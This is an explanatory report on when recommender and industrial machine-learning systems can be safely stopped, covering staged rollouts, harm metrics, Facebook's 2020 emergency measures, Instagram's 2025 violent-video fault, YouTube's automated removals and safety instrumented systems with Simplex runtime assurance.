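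### The stops that technology firms already use

Technology firms routinely stop new versions of their software, and the method needs little change to work on a recommender. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes how Uber does this. In the paper's example, a new feature goes to 1% of users on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone. At each stage before the last, the system compares these users with an equally large control group that does not have the feature. If a metric gets significantly worse, the system alerts the developers, and either they or the system can revert the feature for everyone.

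The small first stage limits the harm. In an app with 100 million users, a fault caught on the first day reaches 1 million. The control group makes the signal more reliable, because a holiday or a big news story affects both groups equally. But on the fifth day there is no control group left, so a fault that appears later can be detected only by comparing the app's current data with its past data.

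A *guardrail metric* is one that a change must not make worse, though the change isn't meant to improve it. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes the rule Spotify uses. A change passes if at least one success metric is significantly better, every guardrail metric is shown not to have worsened by more than an allowed margin, and no metric is significantly worse.

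The second and third conditions treat uncertainty in opposite ways. Suppose a company adds a harm metric so noisy that an experiment can't tell a 20% rise from no rise. A change to the recommender would fail if the company had to show that harm had not risen, but pass if it only had to find no significant rise. A company could therefore add harm to its metrics, choose the weaker test, and still block almost no changes.

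Few published systems include harm among the metrics they monitor. Uber's example metrics are successful logins, orders and crashes. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* uses prediction accuracy and business results. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on staged release concerns software judged on engagement or system metrics. It also describes a problem specific to machine learning, which is that when incoming data are shifting, a model retrained on them may be worse than the one it replaces.

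The omission matters more as people become less involved in running recommenders. *CORAL* (2026) describes a large video service where a language model proposes new settings for the recommender every few days. The system applies them directly to live traffic, and an experiment then measures the effect on watch time and viewing sessions.

Instagram's own health check has a similar gap. Meta tests two properties of each prediction. The first is calibration:

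calibration = predicted click rate / actual click rate

Two measures can show when a recommender's model is unstable. Calibration compares the predicted rate of user actions with the actual rate, and a value of 1 is perfect. Normalised entropy measures how well the model separates what a user will act on from what they will ignore. If either measure leaves its normal range for any prediction, the model counts as unstable, and engineers can receive an alert. This monitoring has uncovered faults that nobody had noticed. But perfect calibration does not show that a recommendation is harmless. If a model predicts that 9% of users will click on a video of a shooting and 9% do, its calibration is exactly 1.

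### What adding harm would take

A harm guardrail needs a number that the platform can compute for each experiment as it runs. Pinterest uses prevalence, the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy. If 5,000 of a day's 10 million post views are of posts promoting self-harm, the prevalence is 0.05%.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures this prevalence every day. The system samples more heavily from posts that are widely seen or look risky, and corrects for this in the estimate. A language model then labels the sample, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review and about 15 times as fast. If prevalence shifts by more than a set amount over a week, the system alerts an engineer.

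Labelling a fresh sample for every experiment would still cost too much, so Xu and colleagues use the classifier score Pinterest already has for each post. Suppose the daily labels show that 60% of views of high-scoring posts are violations, against 0.1% for low-scoring ones. If a new ranker raises the high-scoring share of views from 1% to 2%, estimated prevalence rises from 0.70% to 1.30%. This calculation uses only the logs. Since January 2026, Pinterest has used the method to produce daily estimates for about 100 experiments at once. By combining several days, it can detect relative changes of 2–5%.

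The shortcut is fairly accurate. In about 300 checks, its 95% confidence interval contained the language model's own estimate 92% of the time. It overestimated the effect of the filtering experiment described earlier, giving a fall of 27% when direct labelling gave 19%, possibly because the filter selected posts by the same kind of score that the estimate relies on. Underestimating a change would be worse for a stop condition. If a new ranker promoted harmful posts that the classifier scored low, the estimate would barely move.

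The base-rate problem recurs when harms are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about half of the apparent violations are false. This distorts a comparison between two groups less, because the false flags add almost the same amount to each group's measured prevalence. Suppose a new ranker doubles true prevalence from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the labeller catches 90% of violations. Measured prevalence goes from 0.19% to 0.28%. That captures most of the absolute increase, but the relative increase is measured as 47% instead of 100%, so a threshold set at "50% worse" would miss it.

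Before trusting a sudden increase, Pinterest relabels the same posts and has experts review the most influential ones. That is sensible for a metric with this error rate, but it means the alert starts an investigation instead of stopping anything. A daily measurement will also be slow to catch a fault that does its damage in an afternoon.

### Late labels, organised reports and views

Platforms without such a system must rely on moderators' decisions or users' reports. *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak) cites a finding that more than 70% of moderation decisions on YouTube and Pinterest come over 30 days after the post appeared. Some of those posts may have drawn no attention until shortly before the decision, so the time between the start of harm and the decision could be much shorter. Even so, a stop that waited for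 moderators' decisions would usually come after most of the views.

User reports arrive sooner but are less reliable. Only about 37% of the videos that users flag on YouTube are removed, according to Li and colleagues. Users also rarely report harmful content they were looking for. At Pinterest, the prevalence of harmful content correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

If reports can stop a post, people have a reason to organise mass reporting. A few hundred opponents of a politician could report her speech within minutes and have it held on the day it mattered. A speed trigger can be abused in the same way, because coordinated liking is already a common way to manipulate feeds and could push a rival's post over the threshold. A platform can give more weight to people whose past reports proved right, but a patient group could still build up a good record and then misuse it.

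Finally, views are only a proxy for harm. Joanne Lloyd, a researcher at the University of Wolverhampton, told CBS News that the people most distressed by violent videos seemed to be those who had not sought them out. Prevalence gives their views the same weight as those of willing viewers. It also depends on the platform's policy, because a metric that counted only rule-breaking posts would omit all the real violence that Instagram permits behind a warning screen, which is a good deal.

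### Facebook's failed demotions, 2021–22

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Fact-checkers had reviewed posts from accounts that repeatedly spread false claims, and the ranker was supposed to demote those posts. Instead, it distributed them more widely. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), based on an internal report, puts the increase in views of these accounts' posts at up to 30%. The ranker also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

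The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then kept returning until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The internal report said the fault had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential risks. That figure doesn't measure how many views were harmful. Meta described five episodes in which its metrics rose slightly and temporarily, with no meaningful long-term effect.

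Staged release could hardly have caught this bug, because it dated from 2019 and had no noticeable effect for about two years. By then, there was no control group without it. Rolling back would have meant restoring a ranker roughly two years old. Switching to a chronological feed would have removed the boost, but also every demotion that still worked.

Facebook's engineers did see the 30% rise, which is several times larger than the changes Pinterest can now detect, but they had no action they could take without knowing the cause. A separate filter placed after the ranker could provide one, by keeping posts already marked for demotion out of the feed whenever their views rise too far. The filter would be an interlock between the faulty component and the public, which is where Knight Capital needed one. Facebook's system for deleting posts was separate from the ranker's demotions, and it kept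 working throughout.

### Instagram's violent Reels, February 2025

The second fault was much faster. In the last week of February 2025, Instagram filled the Reels feeds of users around the world with videos of people being shot, beaten and crushed. Duffy, in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*, dates the first complaints to Tuesday 25 February, while CBS News places the surge on Wednesday. Meta announced a fix on Thursday but did not explain the cause. According to The Korea Times (2025), it was unclear how many people were affected. Some affected users had turned on the setting meant to filter out such videos.

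Engagement metrics may well have looked healthy. Matthew Furman, a student who runs more than 40 accounts that post graphic videos, told CBS News that months-old posts suddenly went viral and that he gained about 200,000 followers in a day. He thought Instagram had pushed these videos because they hold viewers' attention best. If he was right, a guardrail on watch time would have shown an improvement.

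A better signal would be the number of recommended views going to posts that Instagram had already marked as "sensitive content", which included many of the videos. The platform could count these views every minute and block all marked posts from recommendations if the count jumped. The threshold could be low, because a false stop would do little harm and would only enforce Meta's existing policy of not recommending violent content.

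The threshold could not be zero unless Instagram changed how it normally runs, because CBS News found more than 300 accounts that the platform recommended even though it had flagged their posts. The rule would also miss harmful posts that Instagram failed to label. Newser's *'Error' Floods Instagram Reels With Violent Content* (2025) notes that some of the videos had no warning. CBS News found that on one day that April, a single account posted a clip of a car hitting a pedestrian and another of a person thrown from a car in a crash, and Instagram labeled only the first.

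## What happened when platforms imposed emergency limits and then lifted them?

Facebook limited its recommender around the 2020 US presidential election and lifted many of the limits that December. False posts spread much less in the weeks around the election and more after the limits were lifted, though other things changed at the same time. People still dispute whether lifting them contributed to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

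### Sixty-three measures

Facebook prepared 63 emergency limits, which it called break-glass measures, according to *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023). They were temporary changes to ranking, recommendations and sharing. Staff of the House committee that investigated the attack wrote this draft from internal documents and interviews, but the committee left it out of its final report.

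Many of the measures lowered posts in the feed instead of deleting them, because Facebook's classifiers were not accurate enough to delete much. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags. One employee wrote that at 95% precision, the level Facebook used for automatic action against hate speech, recall was about 1%. Raising recall to 10% would have required precision to fall below 25%.

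Suppose there are 1,000 hateful posts. The strict setting finds 10 and wrongly flags perhaps one harmless post. The loose setting finds 100 but also flags at least 300 harmless posts. Few people would defend deleting 300 harmless posts to catch 100 hateful ones, but moving all 400 down the feed does much less harm. Facebook therefore demoted each post in proportion to the chance that it was hate speech, so a post with a 10% chance dropped by 10%. The employee estimated that demotion at low thresholds could reach up to 20 times as much hate speech as Facebook was then catching.

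The table shows some of the measures, with dates from the draft.

| Measure | On | Off | After 6 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demote posts in proportion to the chance of hate speech or incitement | 20–29 October, in steps | 3 December | On again until 25 January |
| Slow links to new or unknown websites | 9 October | 10 December | No relaunch listed |
| Demote posts containing keywords for voter-fraud claims | 5 November | 30 November | On again until 30 January, for other false claims |
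| Demote users who repeatedly shared debunked posts | 5 November | 3 December | On again from 14 to 29 January |
| Promote reliable news publishers and demote unreliable ones | 7 November | 10 December | On again from 13 January to 16 February |
| Cap each user's group invitations at 100 a day | Mid-October | 16 December | On again, then lifted |
| Stop recommending political groups | 20 October | Never | Made permanent |

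Facebook called its limit on unknown websites the "virality circuit breaker". It was narrower than the breaker Simpson and Conner had proposed that summer, because it depended on where a link led as well as how fast it spread.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, made some of the most important decisions himself. In April 2020 he held back the strongest form of proportional demotion because it would reduce "meaningful social interactions", Facebook's main measure of engagement. He later allowed it at full strength, but only in an emergency. In October he delayed the news-quality measure because he did not want to change which news sources people saw just before they voted. It took effect four days after the election.

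Politics probably mattered more than money in these arguments. Former committee investigators wrote in Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation* that they had expected to find companies protecting their profits but found little direct evidence of it. Proposals for strong measures more often met resistance for political reasons. The cap on invitations was an exception, which Facebook lifted because it slowed the growth of groups.

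### How Facebook lifted them

Facebook's rule was roughly that an emergency measure could end when the signal that prompted it returned to normal. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Guy Rosen, its vice-president for integrity, explained that the company had responded to specific signals, such as spikes in the number of posts users reported, and turned some measures off gradually as those signals fell. After the election, violence and incitement on Facebook rose by as much as 45% by some counts. By early December the company's metrics for incitement were back at pre-election levels, and it set 8 December as the target date for lifting the limits.

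Demoting posts that incite violence means fewer people see, copy or report them, so the limits themselves lowered the signals Facebook was watching to decide when to lift them. Restarting a pricing program because its fault count fell while it was halted has the same weakness.

Facebook did take some precautions. It reduced the news-quality measure and the virality breaker to 75% strength on 1 December, 50% on 3 December and 25% on 8 December, before switching them off on 10 December. It also extended several measures against incitement, particularly in comments, because incitement was still too common there.

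On 8 December a Facebook employee noted that three measures had ended too early by mistake, including one that froze comments in groups with a lot of hateful or violent speech. Facebook decided not to restore the three measures, partly because the error was "not likely to be obvious". On 3 December its leaders had also discussed a request from Senator Richard Blumenthal to keep the protections until Georgia's Senate runoff on 5 January. They thought the measures were for national events that might overwhelm Facebook's usual systems, and that a state election did not qualify.

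Some employees wanted the news-quality measure to stay. A spokesperson, quoted by Engadget, replied that it had always been temporary. Facebook also broke up the civic integrity team, which had designed the measures, and spread its work across other teams, a change it announced on 2 December, during the rollback.

Sources differ on how many measures Facebook lifted. The draft gives at least 34 of the 63. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), carrying an Associated Press report on leaked documents, gives "as many as 22", from an internal spreadsheet about the response to the attack. The two figures may well come from different lists. By either count, many measures stayed on, as Rosen says.

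### What happened to false posts

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) measured how often Facebook users saw links to more than a thousand news sources, using data released to researchers by Meta, Facebook's parent company. They treated a source as untrustworthy if the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check gave it a mixed or low score for factual reporting. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources was around 24% lower than in the rest of the year they examined (for example, 7.6% instead of 10%).

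The share stayed lower until three weeks after Facebook switched off the news-quality measure for the second time, which suggests a connection. But the measure had also been off from 10 December to 13 January, and a four-month average doesn't show whether the share rose in those five weeks. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election falsehoods may have hidden part of the effect. They got similar results with ratings from another company, NewsGuard.

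An earlier study by Bandy and Diakopoulos found that the news-quality measure had little effect, but Bagchi and colleagues point out that the study reported views for only five prominent outlets. A measure could easily demote hundreds of obscure sites without changing how many views the largest outlets get.

The fullest data come from *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), which covers about a billion posts that US adults shared at least once between July 2020 and the end of January 2021. Most of the analysis covers the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 re-shares. The researchers reconstructed the cascade for each of these, meaning how it spread from one user to the next. Fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 of these posts false.

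From 1 July to 1 December, the number of large cascades fell by about 30% overall, about 70% for political posts and about 90% for false ones. Daily views of large false cascades dropped from about 50 million to almost zero just before the election. In early to mid-December, as Facebook lifted the measures, the number of large false cascades rose about tenfold. Taken at face value, these figures would put the number roughly back at its July level.

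González-Bailón and colleagues consider the simplest explanation for this sequence to be that the limits worked. Interest in politics should have grown as the election approached, so they would have expected more false political posts in October, but the number fell. However, the fall began in July, three months before most of the measures, so some of it needs another explanation. They suspect that Facebook had been tightening its moderation in other ways. They asked Meta for more details of the emergency measures and did not receive them.

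Views of false posts also jumped on the day after the election, when the October measures were already in force. Either those measures were poorly suited to claims about a stolen election, or Facebook couldn't keep up with the number of such claims. Facebook added a second set of limits over the next few days, and views fell to very low levels later in November. Some of that fall may have come from people losing interest as the count ended.

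Some of the tenfold rise in December could be false claims about COVID-19 vaccines that would have spread anyway, because the study counts false posts on any subject and vaccinations began in the United States on 14 December. The study also counts only posts that fact-checkers had reviewed, and Facebook used their ratings to decide which posts to demote.

The fast rollback made these effects harder for Facebook itself to see. Each step lasted two to five days, while 68% of large cascades grew for a week or more, although they grew fastest on the first day. A false post that began spreading when the measure was at 50% strength could still have been spreading after Facebook turned the measure off.

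This evidence doesn't show the effect of each measure separately, because Facebook launched and withdrew dozens of them within weeks of each other and nobody kept a random group of users on the old settings for comparison. With a control group like those Uber uses for new features, Facebook could have answered most of these questions, at least for changes to individual feeds.

### The experiment that ran at the same time

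That autumn, Guess and colleagues ran a randomised experiment comparing Facebook's ranked feed with one that put the newest posts first (*Science*, 2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). The experiment did not test the emergency measures, but it ran from 24 September to 23 December, a period that included the election, most of the measures and the start of their withdrawal.

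When a platform stops its ranker, it usually falls back on a chronological feed. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises an experiment that tested such a feed. On Facebook, switching to chronological order raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. It had no significant effect on political polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout.

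Bagchi and colleagues object that the comparison changed halfway through the experiment, when Facebook was altering the control group's ordinary ranked feed to show fewer untrustworthy sources. The experiment may therefore have measured the benefit of an emergency ranker that Facebook was about to withdraw. A reader could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

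Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's is 59.1. As a rough estimate, if the emergency measures had lowered the ranked figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would shrink from 41% to 22%. The real correction is probably smaller, because Bagchi and colleagues' period covers only a little over half of the experiment, and the two studies define untrustworthy sources differently. The objection therefore weakens the finding a good deal, but the ranked feed would probably still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

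Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might differ with another ranking system, but that caveat didn't mention that the ranking had changed during the experiment. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique of research done jointly with Meta, says none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Guess and several of his co-authors also worked on the cascade study, which discusses the measures at length and treats them as a likely cause of the fall in false posts. *Science* published Bagchi and colleagues' criticism with its own editorial because its editors wanted a more prominent caveat on the original paper, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

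Meta could not censor the findings, and the academics had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. The emergency measures are an example of this problem, because researchers can control who gets which feed without knowing what the company is doing to one of the feeds.

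### Did lifting the limits contribute to 6 January?

The case against Facebook is mainly about timing. It lifted the cap on group invitations on 16 December. Three days later, President Trump told his supporters to come to Washington on 6 January, and people on several platforms began to focus on that date. The committee draft lists no measure that Facebook brought back before the attack. Fortune (2021) reports, from leaked documents, that the company did not use its most powerful limits until the violence had begun. Facebook restored some measures later, such as the news-quality measure on 13 January.

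The cap on invitations is the most relevant measure because the "Stop the Steal" groups grew through mass invitations, 30% of which came from about 0.3% of their members. Facebook later found that the cap had limited 400 people in the first such group on 4 November and 250 the next day.

Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents, became the best-known critic. Facebook expected her to argue that it had relaxed its measures too soon, and it responded in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo sent to staff shortly before her television interview in October 2021. Facebook wrote that it had lifted the measures based on careful analysis, once conditions were more normal. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook handled one part of its election work, and instead blamed those who broke the law and those who incited them.

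Facebook has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the history of the groups gives it some support. The first Stop the Steal group gained about 361,000 members in 22 hours before Facebook removed it on 5 November. By the end of that month there had been 321 such groups, and Facebook had acted against only 43. The limits were on throughout this period, and Michigan Public (2021) reports that the movement spread despite those on recommendations and invitations. By the time Facebook lifted the limits, many of the people who would go to Washington had probably already joined a group or heard the same claims on television.

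Recommendations do not seem to have been the main source of the groups' growth either. Facebook had stopped recommending new and political groups in October and never resumed, which makes it less likely that an earlier or longer stop would have prevented that growth. Removing more of the groups might have prevented it, but Facebook had no rule against false claims that the election was stolen, so its staff had to wait until a group had broken enough other rules.

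In a second experiment from the same research project, researchers removed all re-shared posts from some users' feeds during the election, a stronger limit than most of the emergency measures. According to Iyer, the users saw less political news and less from untrustworthy sources. The change had no detectable effect on whether they thought the election was legitimate or on their support for political violence. This is indirect evidence against a large effect on ordinary users. It is much weaker evidence about the small minority who went to the Capitol, because a change in a few people could easily go undetected in an average over many thousands. The users' friends also still saw re-shared posts, so the experiment could not measure what happens when a false story stops spreading through a whole network.

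Lifting the measures probably let more false posts spread in December, but no study connects that increase to anyone's decision to go to Washington. A stronger criticism of Facebook is that it had a rule for lifting the limits but apparently none for restoring them. On 7 December its security staff judged that the protests were "losing momentum", which was a reasonable ground for relaxing the limits. Trump's call on 19 December should have prompted Facebook to reconsider, and it had 18 days to act. An automatic trigger might not have helped. Nobody has published Facebook's incitement figures for those days, and Brian Fishman, who led its policy on dangerous organisations, recalled seeing really concerning signals only just after 1 January.

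Keeping the limits on would also have had drawbacks. The memo compared the limits to closing all of a town's roads because of a possible threat in one neighbourhood. For example, Facebook had limited live videos that its systems flagged as possibly related to the election, and many of these were ordinary, unrelated videos. The memo gives no count of them, so an outsider can't weigh the harm of another month of limits against the benefit. In February 2021 Facebook estimated that lower invitation limits had reduced the number of people joining groups by 3–5%, with no statistically significant effect on the outcomes it cared about most. Facebook added that the limits seemed to slow fast-growing harmful groups. A benefit confined to a few hundred groups would barely change an average over all groups.

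### YouTube's 2020 removals

YouTube provides better figures on false positives. When it sent many of its human reviewers home in March 2020, it let its automated systems remove more videos without human review. With fewer reviewers, it chose to take down more harmless videos rather than leave up more harmful ones, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

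Between April and June, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, almost twice as many as in the previous quarter. It chose to be strictest with videos that its systems suspected of violent extremism or of harming children, and removals of these more than tripled. The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* reports that YouTube acknowledged also removing more harmless videos in these areas.

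The appeals show part of the cost. The third row comes from Google (2022).

| Period | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2020 | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |
| July–September 2022 | 271,000 | 29,000 | 11% |

The 161,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of those removed. That is a minimum for the error rate, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. Applying the 50% success rate of appeals to every removal would give 5.7 million mistakes, which is surely far too high, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a case. The true number is somewhere between the two, and we can't narrow that range much further from the appeals.

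YouTube had at least prepared for the mistakes by assigning more resources to appeals in advance, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The article also reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views when they came down. While this is the ideal result for a harmful video, it meant that harmless videos lost their entire audience. A successful appeal weeks later may not have helped much if the video was about news from the week it was posted.

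In September, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human reviewers (summarised in Tubefilter, 2020). Two years later, a much smaller share of appeals succeeded, as one would expect if reviewers were preventing mistakes. But YouTube's software and rules had also changed by then, so the figures don't measure the reviewers' contribution.

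YouTube could decide when to end its emergency more easily than Facebook could. It had relied on automatic removal because it lacked reviewers, and it could see directly when it had them again. The automated removals did not make the shortage look smaller.

### Meta's lasting change in 2025

In January 2025 Meta made a different kind of change, ending fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and cutting back automated enforcement on Facebook and Instagram. Its systems would still search for the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, but Meta would usually wait for a user report before acting on less serious ones. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes.

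This was a new policy with no planned end, so it doesn't test the same thing as the 2020 rollback. Ending a temporary limit returns the feed to settings the company has used before, and any rebound should appear within weeks. After a lasting change, people gradually learn what they can post, and the effect may keep growing for months. Meta relaxed some rules on hateful speech at the same time, so some posts that would have counted as violations in 2024 no longer did.

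In May 2025 Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Over the same period, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March.

The fall in mistakes doesn't necessarily mean the systems became more accurate. If a company removes a million posts a month and 15% of the removals are wrong, it makes 150,000 mistakes. If it then removes half as many posts and 15% are still wrong, it makes 75,000. To tell whether accuracy improved, an outsider would need to know what share of removals was wrong before and after the change.

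Violent content rose by only two or three views in every 10,000, but that is 29% to 50% more than before. On a platform with billions of views a day, two in 10,000 is hundreds of thousands a day. Meta attributed the rise partly to more people sharing such content and partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes, but did not publish how much came from each.

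## When can a machine-learning system in industry be stopped safely?

Engineers can safely stop a machine-learning system when a separate device detects danger in time and the plant has a proven safe state, or a simpler controller, to fall back on. Refineries and chemical works have met these conditions with ordinary controllers for decades. Their trigger signals are much better than a social platform's, because a tank overflows at a known level and a gauge can measure how close the liquid is to that level.

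### Control and protection

In a fuel tank that overflows at 10 metres, a learned controller might adjust the inlet valve to save pumping energy, normally keeping the level between 4 and 8 metres. At 9 metres an alarm sounds and an operator should step in. At 9.6 metres a separate system closes a second valve, whatever the controller is doing. Slides from Honeywell (2017) show the same order for process plants in general, with control first, then an alarm, then an automatic trip, then a mechanical shutdown.

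The separate system, called a *safety instrumented system*, has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valve. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) is identical to the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in process plants. It requires enough separation that a fault in an ordinary control system can't disable the protection. The two systems may share a sensor or valve whose failure would both cause the danger and weaken the protection against it, but only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. After the safety system acts, the plant normally stays in its safe state until someone resets it. Staff normally also have a stop button that bypasses the safety system's logic.

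This arrangement suits machine learning because nobody has to understand the controller. The same trip occurs when the level reaches 9.6 metres, whether the cause is bad training data, a software bug or a situation new to the model.

The trip still depends on measuring the right thing. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises plants to measure as directly as possible. In a reactor that needs stirring, for example, measuring the torque on the shaft will show if the blades have fallen off, which measuring its speed will not. HSE also notes that valves and other actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip. A common remedy is a valve with a spring that closes it when the power or signal fails.

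### How reliable does the trip have to be?

IEC 61511 grades protection by its probability of failing when the plant needs it. The grades are *safety integrity levels*, or SILs.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

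Engineers choose the level through a hazard analysis. They list what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad it would be. They then account for the other safeguards and work out how much risk the trip still has to remove. One common method is layer of protection analysis. In its simplest form, as Chambers describes it, engineers start from a single event that could lead to an accident and convert the risk reduction still needed into a probability of failure on demand.

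Suppose an ordinary controller overfills the tank once in ten years. The standard wouldn't allow a much better assumption, because it caps the claim for an ordinary control system at one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to respond correctly to an alarm is 1 in 10. Without a trip, the tank would therefore overflow about once in 100 years. If the site can tolerate one overflow in 20,000 years, then

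required probability of failure = (1/20,000) / (1/100) = 0.005

which calls for SIL 2.

Now suppose the learned controller overfills the tank once a year. The trip's allowed probability of failing when needed falls to 0.0005, so it has to meet SIL 3. The trip doesn't depend on how the controller works, but it must be more reliable if the controller fails more often. If the trip is needed more than about once a year, HSE measures its reliability by dangerous failures per hour instead. A short trial would reveal little about how often the controller fails, as with any rare harm.

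According to IEC 61511, SIL 4 reliability is hard to achieve and maintain, so a plant that seems to need it should usually change its process instead. The written specification must also state how many false stops are acceptable. Designers using IEC 61511 start with a tolerable frequency of accidents, while those using the cost rule start with the cost of each error. Both methods require them to consider false stops as well as missed ones.

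### Three sensors and two votes

A single sensor forces a choice between false stops and missed ones. Several sensors can reduce both. Suppose the tank has three independent level sensors, each of which gives a false trip with probability 0.01 and misses a real hazard with probability 0.05. If the trip requires at least two of them to agree, then

false trip = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

missed hazard = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

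The system now gives about 1/34 as many false trips as one sensor and misses about 1/7 as many hazards. It also works with one sensor stuck, because the other two can still give matching readings.

These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each sensor's faults have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a calibration mistake or sludge in a shared pipe.

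| Sensors needed for a trip | False trip, separate faults | Missed hazard, separate faults | False trip, some shared faults | Missed hazard, some shared faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| Any two of three | 0.0003 | 0.007 | 0.0012 | 0.011 |
| All three | 0.000001 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 0.13 |

With two-of-three voting, shared faults make false trips about four times as common and missed hazards 1.5 times as common. That is enough to move the sensors from the SIL 2 range into SIL 1, even without counting the chance that the valve sticks. The design that trips on any one sensor looked almost certain to catch a hazard, but shared faults make it 40 times as likely to miss one.

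Adding identical sensors does little to protect against a fault that affects them all. HSE recommends different technologies, separate cabling and separate power supplies, and warns that identical control processors that check one another are extremely vulnerable to common faults. Three copies of a neural network trained on the same data would have the same weakness, because all three could give the same wrong output in an unfamiliar situation.

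Protection failed in this way at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, when a tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. A diagram of the causes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) starts with a gauge that stuck. It had stuck so often that staff used alarm clocks to time the filling. The tank's level alarms used the gauge's signal, so they failed with it. The depot also had a separate high-level switch, but it was in the wrong position, and the company that installed and maintained it had not understood how it worked.

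In the worked example, alarms that shared the controller's gauge would not count as protection when the gauge was at fault. The trip would then need a failure probability of 0.0005 (SIL 3), even with the ordinary controller. According to HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, a task group after the explosion recommended layer of protection analysis as a more consistent way to choose the SIL for such tanks.

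### Handing over to a simpler controller

A trip stops production, so operators want few of them. *Runtime assurance* adds a milder step: a simpler controller takes over from the learned one, and the plant keeps running. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

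The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still prevent the harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the safe controller can take over from it and never break a safety limit, even allowing for the physical system's momentum.

Suppose the two controllers must keep the fuel below 9 metres. The level can rise by at most 2 centimetres a minute. The safe controller closes the inlet valve, which takes ten minutes, so the level could rise by another 20 centimetres after it takes over. Every level up to 8.8 metres is therefore recoverable. The monitor checks every five minutes, and the level could rise by 10 centimetres between checks, so the handover has to come at 8.7 metres. The system then repeats these steps:

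1. The learned controller proposes a valve setting.
2. The monitor reads the level and compares it with 8.7 metres.
3. If the level is lower, the learned controller's setting goes to the valve.
4. If it is higher, the safe controller takes over and closes the valve.

A real plant has many interacting quantities, so a single number may not capture which states are recoverable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors that calculate, within the time available, which states the plant could reach next. It also notes that the safe controller need not do the same job as the learned one. The tank's safe controller can waste energy and fill the tank slowly as long as it prevents an overflow.

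Auto GCAS, for example, keeps a fighter jet from hitting the ground. Its safe controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

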